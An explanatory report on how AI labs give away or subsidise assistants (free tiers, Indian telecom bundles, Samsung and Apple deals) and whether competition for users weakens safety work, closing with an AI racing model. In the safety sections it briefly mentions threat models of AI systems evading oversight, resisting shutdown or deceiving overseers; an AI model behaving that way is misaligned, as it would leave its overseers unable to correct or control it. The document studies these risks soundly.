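# Free and subsidised AI assistants: competition for users and its effect on AI safety

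## Background: free assistants, lock-in and what counts as safety spending

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and its competitors include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI and xAI's Grok. The companies that develop the most capable general models (labs) offer much of this service free. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users, in which only 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's had a paid plan, including plans provided by an employer or school. Labs also pay phone makers to carry their apps, and mobile operators include AI subscriptions with their plans. Subsidised distribution means supplying an assistant below cost, or paying for its placement, to win users.

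People disagree about whether free and subsidised AI assistants matter for AI safety. They might, partly because free AI costs its supplier more than free software did.

### What a free answer costs

Ordinary software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, so a company pays very little to give its word processor to another million people. But an AI assistant needs new computation for every reply. The model builds the reply one token (a fragment of text about the size of a short word) at a time, and each token takes a fresh round of calculation on specialised chips. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of inference prices, the cost of each extra token comes from chips, memory bandwidth and energy. Serving many requests together lowers that cost until the hardware reaches capacity. Each free user therefore adds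 to a company's running costs, and the heaviest users add the most.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that in the four months from August 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship, the company had about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference for paying and free users. That leaves a gross margin (the share of revenue that remains after the direct cost of serving customers) of around 30%, compared with the 60 to 80% typical for software. These are outsiders' estimates based on press reports and company statements, and the 90% range for the margin is 25 to 45%, still well below the software norm.

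A lab can make free use cheaper by running it on a smaller model. Among slightly older models, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* lists $0.15 per million tokens for OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini and $15 for Anthropic's large Claude Opus, a hundredfold gap. A lab can also earn money from free users by showing them ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives infrastructure costs as a reason for showing ads on its free and cheapest paid plans. When the test began in February 2026, free users could opt out of the ads if they accepted fewer messages a day.

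### Three channels

The free tier is the version of an assistant that anyone can use without paying, usually with limits or advertising. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, free ChatGPT users can send unlimited everyday text messages, but image creation, file uploads and data analysis have separate limits, and ads may appear in some countries. Text messages became unlimited only in August 2026. The free tier runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its line according to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*.

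A telecom bundle includes an AI subscription in a mobile or broadband plan at no extra charge. In July 2025 the Indian operator Airtel (2025) offered all 360 million of its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search engine.

A default placement deal makes one assistant the one that a phone, browser or app opens unless the user changes it. The lab expects that many users never will. Preinstallation is milder, since the app is already on the phone but need not be the one that opens. Google has paid Samsung to preinstall Gemini since January 2025. Nylen reported from a federal antitrust trial, in *Google paid Samsung ‘enormous sums’ for Gemini AI app installs*, that Samsung receives a fixed monthly sum for each device and a share of Gemini's revenue from subscriptions and ads. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had also made Samsung offers. The judge in that case later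 required Google to renegotiate its default contracts every year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025).

Not every deal with a phone maker is a subsidy, though. Google's technology will also power Apple's Siri, and Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites earlier reporting that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year.

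### Why a user won might be a user kept

Giving an assistant away makes commercial sense if enough of the users stay and eventually bring in money. Lifetime value, the discounted profit a company expects from one user over the time that user stays, puts a number on this. In a stripped-down version, suppose a free user costs the lab *c* a month for *T* months, then becomes a paying customer with probability *p*. A paying customer yields a margin of *m* a month and stays for each further month with probability *r* (shaded down slightly, since later money is worth less). The lifetime value is then

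*V* = *p* × *m* / (1 − *r*) − *c* × *T*

In a made-up example, a lab spends $1 a month on each free user for a year, one user in twenty converts to a paid plan, and each paying user brings a margin of $10 a month. The lab loses $2 per sign-up if *r* is 0.95 and gains about $4.70 if *r* is 0.97. A small change in retention can therefore decide whether the giveaway is profitable, so it matters a good deal what, if anything, keeps users from leaving.

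A switching cost is whatever a user loses by moving to a rival, such as money, effort, habits or stored history. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep users from leaving, even when a rival is as good or better. Multi-homing, or using several competing services at once, weakens lock-in because a person who already uses two assistants loses little by moving from one to the other. The classic work on switching costs, which Zou cites, found that they soften competition and entrench the market leader.

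A product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each person as others join, as with a telephone or a messaging app. Chatbots have little of this, since a neighbour's ChatGPT account does not make one's own more useful. A chatbot with many users could benefit indirectly by attracting more people to build add-ons, but OpenAI no longer lets personal accounts create or publish GPTs, its customised versions of ChatGPT. Users' conversations might also help a lab train better models, which would favour the lab with the most users, but this advantage in quality would not stop users from leaving for a better model elsewhere.

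Stored memory looks like a more likely source of lock-in. An assistant that has kept two years of a person's projects, preferences and confidences gives answers that a new one cannot match on its first day. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving then becomes psychologically as well as practically harder, and predicts that this effect will weaken where users can take their history to another provider. Labs have begun to make that possible. In March 2026 Anthropic let Claude users import what ChatGPT or Gemini had stored about them, which takes less than a minute according to Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds*. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) describes a similar tool for Gemini. Users paste a prompt into their old assistant and copy the resulting summary into Gemini, and they can also upload a file of past chats.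 *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that where lock-in consists only of the work of switching, AI agents will do that work and the lock-in will disappear. Some users may still care about details that a summary leaves out.

Habit is another possible source of lock-in, but it is harder to measure. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 active users in late 2025 and found that people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. They interpret this as attachment to the first tool people use. But respondents chose their own first assistant, so the gap could equally reflect taste.

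In the smaller of the two surveys on multi-homing, 82% of those who gave complete answers used two or more assistants, and Awan and colleagues concluded that switching costs are negligible. But they recruited largely through technology forums on Reddit, whose members probably try more assistants than most people do. Zou's sample is closer to American users in general. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. So many people know the alternatives and still rely on one assistant. The survey cannot settle whether they do so out of contentment or inertia.

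### Two meanings of safety

"Safety" covers two quite different jobs, and an argument that holds for one can fail for the other.

Product safety means preventing harm to users of a released assistant, such as harm from bad medical advice or encouragement of self-harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which language models trained further to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests barely changed.

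Catastrophic-risk safety is work to prevent large-scale misuse of powerful models or the loss of human control over them. The leading example of misuse is biological weapons. Several labs released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Loss of control might come about if AI systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, according to a summary of the Safety Report by the legal blog Inside Privacy. Experts differ widely on how likely that is.

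A person who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot can complain, sue or leave, and so can their family, but the victims of an engineered pathogen may never have used the chatbot. Some of the hazard also comes from systems no customer has used, because leading labs hold internal models more capable than those they sell, as Bengio and colleagues note. A lab with a billion users might therefore have strong reasons to make its assistant gentle with teenagers but no additional reason to test an unreleased model for its ability to deceive its overseers. Some cases fall in between, such as a filter that refuses questions about pathogens, which is part of the product but also protects outsiders, or fake intimate images, which hurt people who never used the tool but are not a catastrophe. Still, the plausibility of most claims about free assistants and safety depends on whether safety means protecting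 users or preventing catastrophes.

### Three claims on the same chips

A lab can use its computing power for inference (answering customers' requests), capability research or safety research. Only inference is easy to see from outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about equally between inference and R&D in 2025, with R&D taking a larger share in 2024. Another Epoch AI table lists Anthropic's 2025 spending as $4.1 billion on research computing, $2.7 billion on inference and $2.9 billion on staff. Neither source has a figure for safety research.

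Research computing includes experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data and models that the company never releases, as well as the final run that produces a named model (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Safety experiments are also included somewhere in this total.

Even with full access to a lab's books, an accountant would struggle to separate safety spending from other spending. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has chapters on assessing the risk of losing control, which is clearly safety work, and on verifying that a system works as specified, which any paying customer would also want. Some safety spending is also inference spending, because an automatic filter has to run on every message it screens. A lab could therefore honestly report a large or small safety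 budget for the same work.

In the short run the three uses compete, because a chip answering a free user's question can't run an experiment at the same time. Over a year or two, total capacity can grow. OpenAI's went from about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and a large audience helps persuade investors to pay for such growth. Free users might therefore leave less capacity for research or help to fund it.

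### Harm that falls on outsiders

Markets handle some of these risks badly even when products aren't free. Bengio and colleagues argue that many harms from AI fall on third parties and may be diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace. Companies therefore don't bear the full consequences and have too little reason to prevent them. Competition makes this worse, because a lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

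The two steps are independent. A lab with no rivals would still spend too little on protecting strangers, since it would not pay for most of the damage. Rivalry also makes delay more costly. Racing, in this sense, means developing or releasing faster and with less care than a lab would without pressure from rivals. The cost of delay depends on how readily users switch. A month of extra testing costs a lab much more if users leave within weeks for a better model than if they stay. The Safety Report's argument concerns competition in general and does not single out free tiers or bundles. It also offers little measurement of how much competition has actually reduced care, and it notes that several leading labs have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, with limited evidence so far on whether these work in the long run.

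### The questions in dispute

People disagree about whether subsidised distribution makes labs race, diverts money and computing power from safety work, and gives regulators leverage over labs. Some argue that buying users makes labs less careful, because a lab that has paid for an audience risks losing it if a rival releases first. Others argue that a large, settled user base makes a lab more careful, because it has more to lose from a scandal and less to lose from a month's delay. A third view is that giveaways have little effect on safety, because labs would build at much the same speed, and spend much the same on safety, if every user paid full price.

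## What AI companies have given away, and through which partners

Between July and November 2025, three companies offered Indians free AI subscriptions lasting a year or more. The offers nominally covered most of the country's internet users. Elsewhere, companies have run smaller promotions, paid people to open an app, and negotiated with phone makers for a place on their phones.

### India

Perplexity made the first offer, through Airtel, on 17 July 2025. Airtel's mobile, home internet and satellite television customers could claim 12 months of Perplexity Pro by logging in to Airtel's app. Airtel put the subscription's price at ₹17,000 a year. Subscribers got more in-depth searches, file analysis and a choice of models from other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude.

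The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had also discussed having the Indian operator Jio, Airtel's larger rival, distribute ChatGPT, and had considered cutting its $20 monthly price to a few dollars, according to Outlook Business' *Airtel Beats Jio to AI Chatbot Punch with Perplexity Tie-Up*. In August OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India on its own. The plan, ChatGPT Go, cost ₹399 a month (between $4 and $5) and had ten times the free tier's limits on messages, images and file uploads. Around the same time Google gave Indian students its premium Gemini plan, then ₹19,500 a year, for free, according to Inc42's *Jio Moment In AI Race?*.

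Jio then partnered with Google. On 30 October the two companies announced that they would give customers on Jio's unlimited 5G plans 18 months of Google AI Pro, starting with those aged 18 to 25. Jio's parent company, Reliance Industries, valued the offer at ₹35,100 a person in its press release, *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India's AI Revolution* (2025). The offer included higher limits on Google's best model at the time, image and video generation, and two terabytes of cloud storage.

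Five days later OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year in India, without partnering with a telecom operator. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go now free for one year in India* (2025), new users and people on the free tier qualified, while subscribers to a more expensive plan first had to cancel it and wait for the billing period to end.

| Offer | Partner | Free period | List price | Stated reach | Dates | Afterwards |
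|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | Airtel (India) | 12 months | ₹17,000 a year | All 360 million customers | From 17 July 2025 | No renewal price in Airtel's announcement |
| Google AI Pro | Jio (India) | 18 months | ₹35,100 for the period | Unlimited 5G customers, ages 18–25 first | 30 October 2025 to mid-November 2026 for new claims | Existing users keep it for their 18 months on a plan of ₹349 or more |
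| ChatGPT Go | None (India) | 12 months | ₹399 a month | New, free-tier and existing Go users in India | Sign-up from 4 November 2025 | Renews at ₹399 a month unless cancelled |
| ChatGPT Go | Revolut (bank) | 3 months | Standard monthly rate | Eligible personal customers | 30 July 2026 to 29 July 2027 | Renews at the standard rate |
| ChatGPT Plus | None | 12 months | $20 a month in the US | Military service members, veterans and retirees | One claim per person | Renews at the standard rate |

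The list prices are a poor guide to what the companies gave up. Multiplying ₹17,000 by 360 million customers gives about ₹6.1 trillion, more than half of Reliance's entire revenue in the year to March 2025, but this assumes that every Airtel customer claimed the subscription and would otherwise have bought it. The 360 million were the customers eligible for the offer, and far fewer may have claimed it. Very few Indians were buying AI subscriptions. Indian users had spent $8 million on ChatGPT subscriptions since 2023, compared with $330 million from Americans, according to Sensor Tower data cited by Inc42. At $20 a month, $8 million pays for 400,000 months of service. OpenAI therefore lost little subscription income by making a plan free in India, and its main expense was the extra computing.

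By December 2026 these offers were closing or starting to run out. The earliest Airtel customers' year ended in July. Jio has stopped giving Google AI Pro to new customers and offers Canva, a design tool, instead (Chouhan, 2026, *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*). Someone who claimed the Google plan just before it closed could keep it until about May 2028.

The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026, and Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) explained how to stop the ₹399 charge. Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (2026) reports that some subscribers who tried to cancel in August saw a discounted price of ₹99 a month for three months.

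Go has also changed since people signed up for it. A higher message limit was one of its main attractions in 2025, but free accounts gained unlimited everyday text in August 2026, so the two plans no longer differ on this. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* now describes a plan with higher limits on images, file uploads and data analysis, and a longer memory within conversations. An Indian user deciding in November 2026 whether to start paying would therefore have got only a slight improvement on a free product that was already good.

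### Bundles and promotions elsewhere

Before Perplexity's deal with Airtel, SoftBank in Japan offered its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro from June 2024, and SK Telecom in South Korea followed later that year. In France, the operator Free added Le Chat Pro, the French lab Mistral's paid assistant, to its mobile plans in February 2025, at no charge for the first 12 months.

The bank Revolut has also included Perplexity Pro with some of its accounts, and its *Promotion terms* set out a more recent offer of three free months of ChatGPT Go. When the trial ends, OpenAI charges the customer directly unless they cancelled at least 24 hours before the billing date. OpenAI makes a similar offer without a partner to current and former members of the military, who get a year of the more expensive ChatGPT Plus and then pay the standard rate unless they cancel.

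Chinese companies' assistants were already free to use, so before the Lunar New Year of February 2026 the companies paid people to try them. Alibaba announced a budget of 3 billion yuan to promote its Qwen app, partly through vouchers for food and drink that people ordered by asking the assistant. Tencent announced 1 billion yuan in cash gifts through its Yuanbao app, and Baidu announced 500 million yuan through its own app. The three budgets total 4.5 billion yuan, or roughly $640 million at seven yuan to the dollar, though they were announced before the holiday and actual spending may have differed. A cash gift costs the company a fixed amount on the day, unlike the free year-long subscriptions offered in India, which cost more the more people use them.

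### Places on the phone

Users have to claim a subscription that comes in a bundle, whereas an assistant preinstalled on a phone also reaches people who never looked for one. In some of these phone deals the AI company has paid the phone maker, and in others the phone maker has paid the AI company.

Apple announced in June 2024 that Siri, its voice assistant, could soon pass questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT if the user agreed, and released the feature that December. The press reported at the time that neither company was paying the other. The arrangement put ChatGPT on hundreds of millions of devices and gave Apple answers that Siri could not produce. Apple's executives said from the start that they hoped to add other companies' models. Elon Musk's xAI nevertheless sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the arrangement was exclusive and shut out competitors such as Grok.

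Under the agreement that Apple and Google confirmed in January 2026, Apple pays Google, reportedly about $1 billion a year. Apple's users still deal with Siri, so Google earns revenue but doesn't gain Gemini users as it does through Jio. Apple kept its ChatGPT connection when it announced the deal, so the agreement did not remove OpenAI from the iPhone.

In the Samsung deal, Google pays the phone maker. Nylen's report of a monthly fee per device and a share of Gemini revenue drew on testimony in the search antitrust case. A Google executive also testified that the agreement was to run for at least two years from January 2025, but the court has since barred exclusive deals for Gemini and limited default contracts to one year. In February 2026 Samsung added a second outside assistant alongside Gemini, announcing that owners of its new Galaxy S26 phones could call up Perplexity by voice. The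 companies did not publish the financial terms.

A company that owns a popular app can distribute its assistant without a partner. Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push*, a survey of free AI in India, notes that Meta puts its assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook at no charge. Google can promote Gemini through its search engine and Android. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity have no comparable platforms, which probably explains why OpenAI and Perplexity have been so active in seeking out operators and phone makers.

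### How a bundle works commercially

A Jio customer can activate Google AI Pro through Jio's app and keep it free for 18 months, as long as she stays on an unlimited 5G plan of ₹349 or more. At one payment a month, she pays Jio at least ₹6,282 over that period. Google AI Pro has a list price of ₹1,950 a month, more than five times the ₹349 minimum. She may value it at far less than that, but she loses it if she moves to Airtel.

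Operators want this because customers leave easily and prices are hard to raise. In May 2025 Airtel added 275,000 mobile subscribers while Jio added 2.7 million, and Outlook Business interpreted the Perplexity deal as an attempt to stand out and keep customers from leaving. In richer markets the motive has more to do with price. Operators used to charge more for a larger data allowance, but that stops working once many customers have unlimited data. They need something else to justify a dearer plan, as Martusewicz-Kulinska and Rebbeck (2025), in *Telecoms operators are hoping to defend ASPU by bundling in AI products*, explain. (ASPU is the industry's abbreviation for average spending per user.)

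Martusewicz-Kulinska and Rebbeck doubt that the advantage will last, because most operators offer a standard product unconnected to the phone service, which customers can also get from a bank or directly from the AI company. They name SK Telecom as one of the few to have built AI into its core service. Events in India have fitted their prediction. Airtel advertised its Perplexity deal as exclusive, but within four months Jio had its own offer, and ChatGPT Go was free to customers of every network. Jio's later switch to Canva suggests it saw the AI plan as one perk among several.

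Answering customers' questions costs money. Google AI Pro runs on Google's own models, and Google also stores the customer's files, but Perplexity's subscribers can choose other companies' models. When an Airtel customer selected Claude, Perplexity presumably had to pay Anthropic for the answer, so part of the cost of its giveaway became revenue for a competitor.

It is unclear whether the operators pay the AI companies, since neither Airtel nor Reliance announced a wholesale price. Outlook Business' *Reliance Ties Up with Google to Offer Gemini Pro Plan Free* reported that the offer came "without any additional cost to Jio", which would mean Google bears the whole expense, though "Jio" may be a mistake for "Jio's customers". The free plan was part of a larger agreement in which Reliance's AI subsidiary agreed to promote Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for companies, and to help Indian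 organisations get access to Google's AI chips. Google could lose money on free users and recover it from corporate clients, and outsiders would have no way to separate the losses from the income.

A low Indian price makes a giveaway hard to recover from subscriptions alone, even if 5% of free users become subscribers. Tarun Pathak, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians* that even 5% would be a significant number. If 5% of the people on a free year of ChatGPT Go then subscribe at $4.50 a month, and 95% of subscribers stay from each month to the next, the average subscriber stays 20 months and pays $90. That is $4.50 for every person who took the free year. Even if serving subscribers cost OpenAI nothing, it would break even only if each free user cost less than about 38 cents a month. With 97% staying, the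 limit rises to about 63 cents. These retention rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out advertising and any value in the conversations themselves.

The AI company also gets whatever users type into the assistant, which shows how Indians phrase questions and mix languages. OpenAI may use Go subscribers' conversations to improve its models unless they opt out. Outlook Business wrote that AI companies work with operators partly to gain access to "vast pools of user data", but the Airtel and Reliance announcements do not mention any transfer of customer records.

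OpenAI's direct offer required users to register a credit card or an account on UPI, India's instant bank-payment system, to claim the free year. This gave OpenAI the payment details that an operator would normally hold. BestMediaInfo's *Free ChatGPT Go in India* reported that UPI users might see a ₹1 hold each month, which their bank would refund. The subscription renewed monthly, free for twelve months and then at full price, so users who did nothing became paying customers in the thirteenth month. This is a big commercial advantage over the ordinary free tier, where users have to decide to pay and then provide a card.

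### What the companies say, and how analysts read it

The companies publicly said they made these offers to widen access to AI. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said the free year would help more Indians "easily access and benefit from advanced AI", according to Inc42's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Go Free For Users In India*. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, described the Airtel offer in similar terms. In Google's announcement, *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*, Woodward and Ben-Yair (2025) wrote of bringing the company's most powerful models to more people across India. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance, said he wanted AI services to reach all 1.45 billion Indians.

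Reliance also alluded to language, saying that it and Google would explore local features to suit India's "rich cultural and linguistic diversity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to giving a commercial reason in a podcast days before the launch of ChatGPT Go. According to Inc42, he described India as a huge market because people there used the product a lot and gave a lot of feedback.

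Analysts put more weight on charging users later. Pathak said the plan was to get Indians "hooked" on AI and then ask them to pay. Many commentators compared the plan with Jio's entry into the phone market in 2016, when the operator gave away calls and months of mobile data, brought millions online and became the country's largest network. Mohammad Faisal, chief analyst at the research firm TechArc, thought the immediate aim was detailed data on Indian users, with revenue to follow. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity did not respond to the BBC's questions.

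The terms of the offers fit the habit explanation well. A company that only wants to widen access doesn't need a stored payment method or automatic renewal, and a student who adopts an assistant at 19 may use it for decades. The data explanation is weaker. Google already had a vast amount of data from Indian users of Search and Android, and OpenAI could learn from conversations on its ordinary free tier. A better plan might bring in longer and more varied conversations, but that alone probably would not justify giving away a year of it.

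Some revenue forecasts also look optimistic. Faisal suggested to Outlook Business that AI platforms would have "hundreds of millions" of customers if only 10 or 20% of India's digital users subscribed. India had about one billion internet subscriptions in mid-2025, so 10% would be 100 million people, a number that ChatGPT's paying users worldwide only recently passed.

Ankush Sabharwal, the founder of the Indian AI company CoRover, rejected the comparison with Jio. He told Inc42 that cheap mobile data met a need people already had, and that he did not think AI models had yet done the same for most Indians. Inc42 saw the same pattern in ChatGPT's image generator, which was very popular in India earlier in 2025 but led to few subscriptions. Sabharwal competes with these companies through his BharatGPT, but the Sensor Tower figures are consistent with his view.

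### How many people use them

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and was about to reach 700 million in early August, according to a statement by Turley quoted in Willison (2025). The August figure came just after the Airtel offer and before OpenAI's own giveaway in India. By late February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. CTV News reported at the end of July that OpenAI had passed one billion active users, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion.

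OpenAI had expected to reach a billion users seven months earlier than it did, The Information reported from company data, but growth slowed in the autumn of 2025 after a backlash against its GPT-5 model and stronger competition. Growth then picked up. In early November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, put the figure at 1.2 billion, which IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) described as a gain of 200 million in two months. OpenAI had given free users unlimited text messages in August, which may have helped, but it also released new models and features over the same period.

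Google's Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, when the Jio offer began. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reports 950 million by July 2026. That figure is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count, because a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once in four weeks. Gemini's weekly audience must therefore be smaller than 950 million. The worldwide totals also don't show how much of either company's growth came from free subscriptions in India.

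The number of people who pay for ChatGPT has grown faster than the number who don't. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. By 3 December it had over 100 million paying users among more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The paying share rose from between 6 and 7% to about 8%, though it would be lower if OpenAI counts people given a free year as subscribers. Even 8% is a quarter of the share that Zou found among American users. On these figures, about 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying.

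## The case that buying users makes labs less careful

Critics of free and subsidised assistants worry that labs will rush safety testing while people are still choosing which one to use. A user who settles on a competitor's assistant is hard to win back, so each lab has a reason to reach people first, and testing slows it down.

This argument combines theories of switching costs with theories of races to build powerful technology. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, come closest to joining the two. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, and they listed switching costs among the rewards for being first. All three worked at OpenAI, which repeated the warning in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). Others hold parts of the view. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum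 and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear a race to the bottom on safety, but between the United States and China, with no customers involved. The US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 accused it of a "reckless pursuit of profit", according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), but that allegation concerns product safety.

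### Bargains first, profits later

Companies sometimes raise switching costs on purpose. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors to stop competitors from selling blades that fitted. Switching costs can be large even for trivial goods. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) cites an estimate that households changing their brand of breakfast cereal behaved as if the change cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands.

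The survey's simplest model has two identical firms, two periods and one customer. Suppose serving the customer costs ₹100 in each period, and switching firms would cost the customer ₹60. In the second period, the firm that has the customer can charge just under ₹160, because its competitor can't go below ₹100 and switching would cost the customer another ₹60. Both firms foresee this ₹60 profit, so in the first period they bid against each other until the price falls to ₹40. In general, the price is *c* − *s* in the first period and *c* + *s* in the second, where *c* is the cost of serving the customer and *s* is the switching cost. If *s* equals *c*, the first period is free. If *s* is larger than *c*, firms pay people to join, much as Tencent and Baidu did with their cash gifts in February 2026.

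In this version the customer pays ₹200 in total, as she would with no switching costs, even if she does not foresee the later price. Farrell and Klemperer think that real markets usually work less well, and two of their reasons bear on safety. First, a very low introductory price attracts people who leave when the offer ends, so firms may stop cutting prices and spend their expected profits on something else, such as excessive marketing. Second, a firm can exploit locked-in customers by lowering quality as well as by raising the price. In an assistant, lower quality could mean more advertising, a cheaper model or weaker safeguards.

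The bidding continues when new customers keep arriving. Farrell and Klemperer write the value of a firm in period *t* as

*V*(*t*) = *profit*(*t*) + *δ* × *V*(*t*+1)

where *δ* is the discount factor, the worth today of one rupee received a period later, and next period's value depends on how many customers the firm has now. A firm that cared only about this period's profit would charge more. One that looks ahead gives up some profit today to have more customers tomorrow, and it gives up more when the market is growing quickly. Firms with few customers have the most reason to do this, since a firm with many would lose a lot of income by cutting the price for everybody.

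BestMediaInfo's *Why Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT are free in India* (2025) interprets the Indian offers similarly. It also calls them defensive, because a deal with Airtel or Jio gives an AI company a channel that competitors will struggle to take over without a similar bundle.

The theory concerns prices, but the same reasoning applies to anything else that brings in customers today, such as an earlier release. Once several good assistants are free, a lab can't attract people by charging less, and paying them directly draws in people who only want the money. An obvious alternative is to offer a better model. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suggested that OpenAI wanted advertising income partly to give free users its most powerful models, hoping they would use ChatGPT more.

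### What a month's delay costs

Lifetime value shows how much lock-in could raise the stakes. Suppose that a paying user in India yields a margin of ₹200 a month, about half the price of ChatGPT Go. The chance that she stays for another month is 0.95, and a rupee next month is worth 0.99 of a rupee now, so each month is worth 0.9405 (0.95 × 0.99) times as much as the one before. Her lifetime value is

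200 / (1 − 0.9405) ≈ ₹3,361

If a free year costs the lab ₹1,200 per person, the lab breaks even when 1,200 / 3,361, or about 36%, of them become paying customers. Spreading the cost over the year and allowing for the wait until the first payment raises this to about 38%. If the monthly chance of staying were only 0.5, a paying user would be worth about ₹396, and the lab would lose money even if everyone started paying.

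These figures are invented, but 36% is far above what companies have achieved so far. According to Michigan Public (2026), only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, and about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide now pay. Even if 99% of subscribers stayed each month, the break-even rate in this example would be 12%. A lab that offers such a year must expect to serve people for much less than ₹100 a month or to gain from them other than through subscriptions.

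The same figures show how much lock-in raises the cost of delaying a release. If a lab spends an extra month on testing and loses 100,000 would-be paying customers to a competitor, the delay costs it about ₹336 million with lock-in, at ₹3,361 per customer. Without lock-in, the delay costs about ₹40 million, at ₹396 per customer, so lock-in makes it about 8.5 times as expensive.

The comparison assumes that the lab loses the same number of people in both cases, which is reasonable only for people who have not yet chosen an assistant. Someone who already uses the lab's assistant and finds switching troublesome will probably wait out the month. The 8.5 therefore matters most in markets where many people are still choosing their first assistant. India was such a market in 2025, and ChatGPT's 200 million new weekly users in the autumn of 2026 suggest that much of the world still is.

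### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster.

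Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 finds a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with cutting precautions. When *μ* is large, abilities differ so widely that a team gains little by cutting its precautions.

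How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team is then better off by *e*. The cost is an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Neither side of the bargain outweighs the other when

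*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

and if this comes to 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take bigger risks than strong ones. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead *Δ* over the second team. It chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ* is at least *e*. The leader can't be safer than this, because the second team would then gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it.

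Entering some values into the formulas for the three cases gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Weight of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

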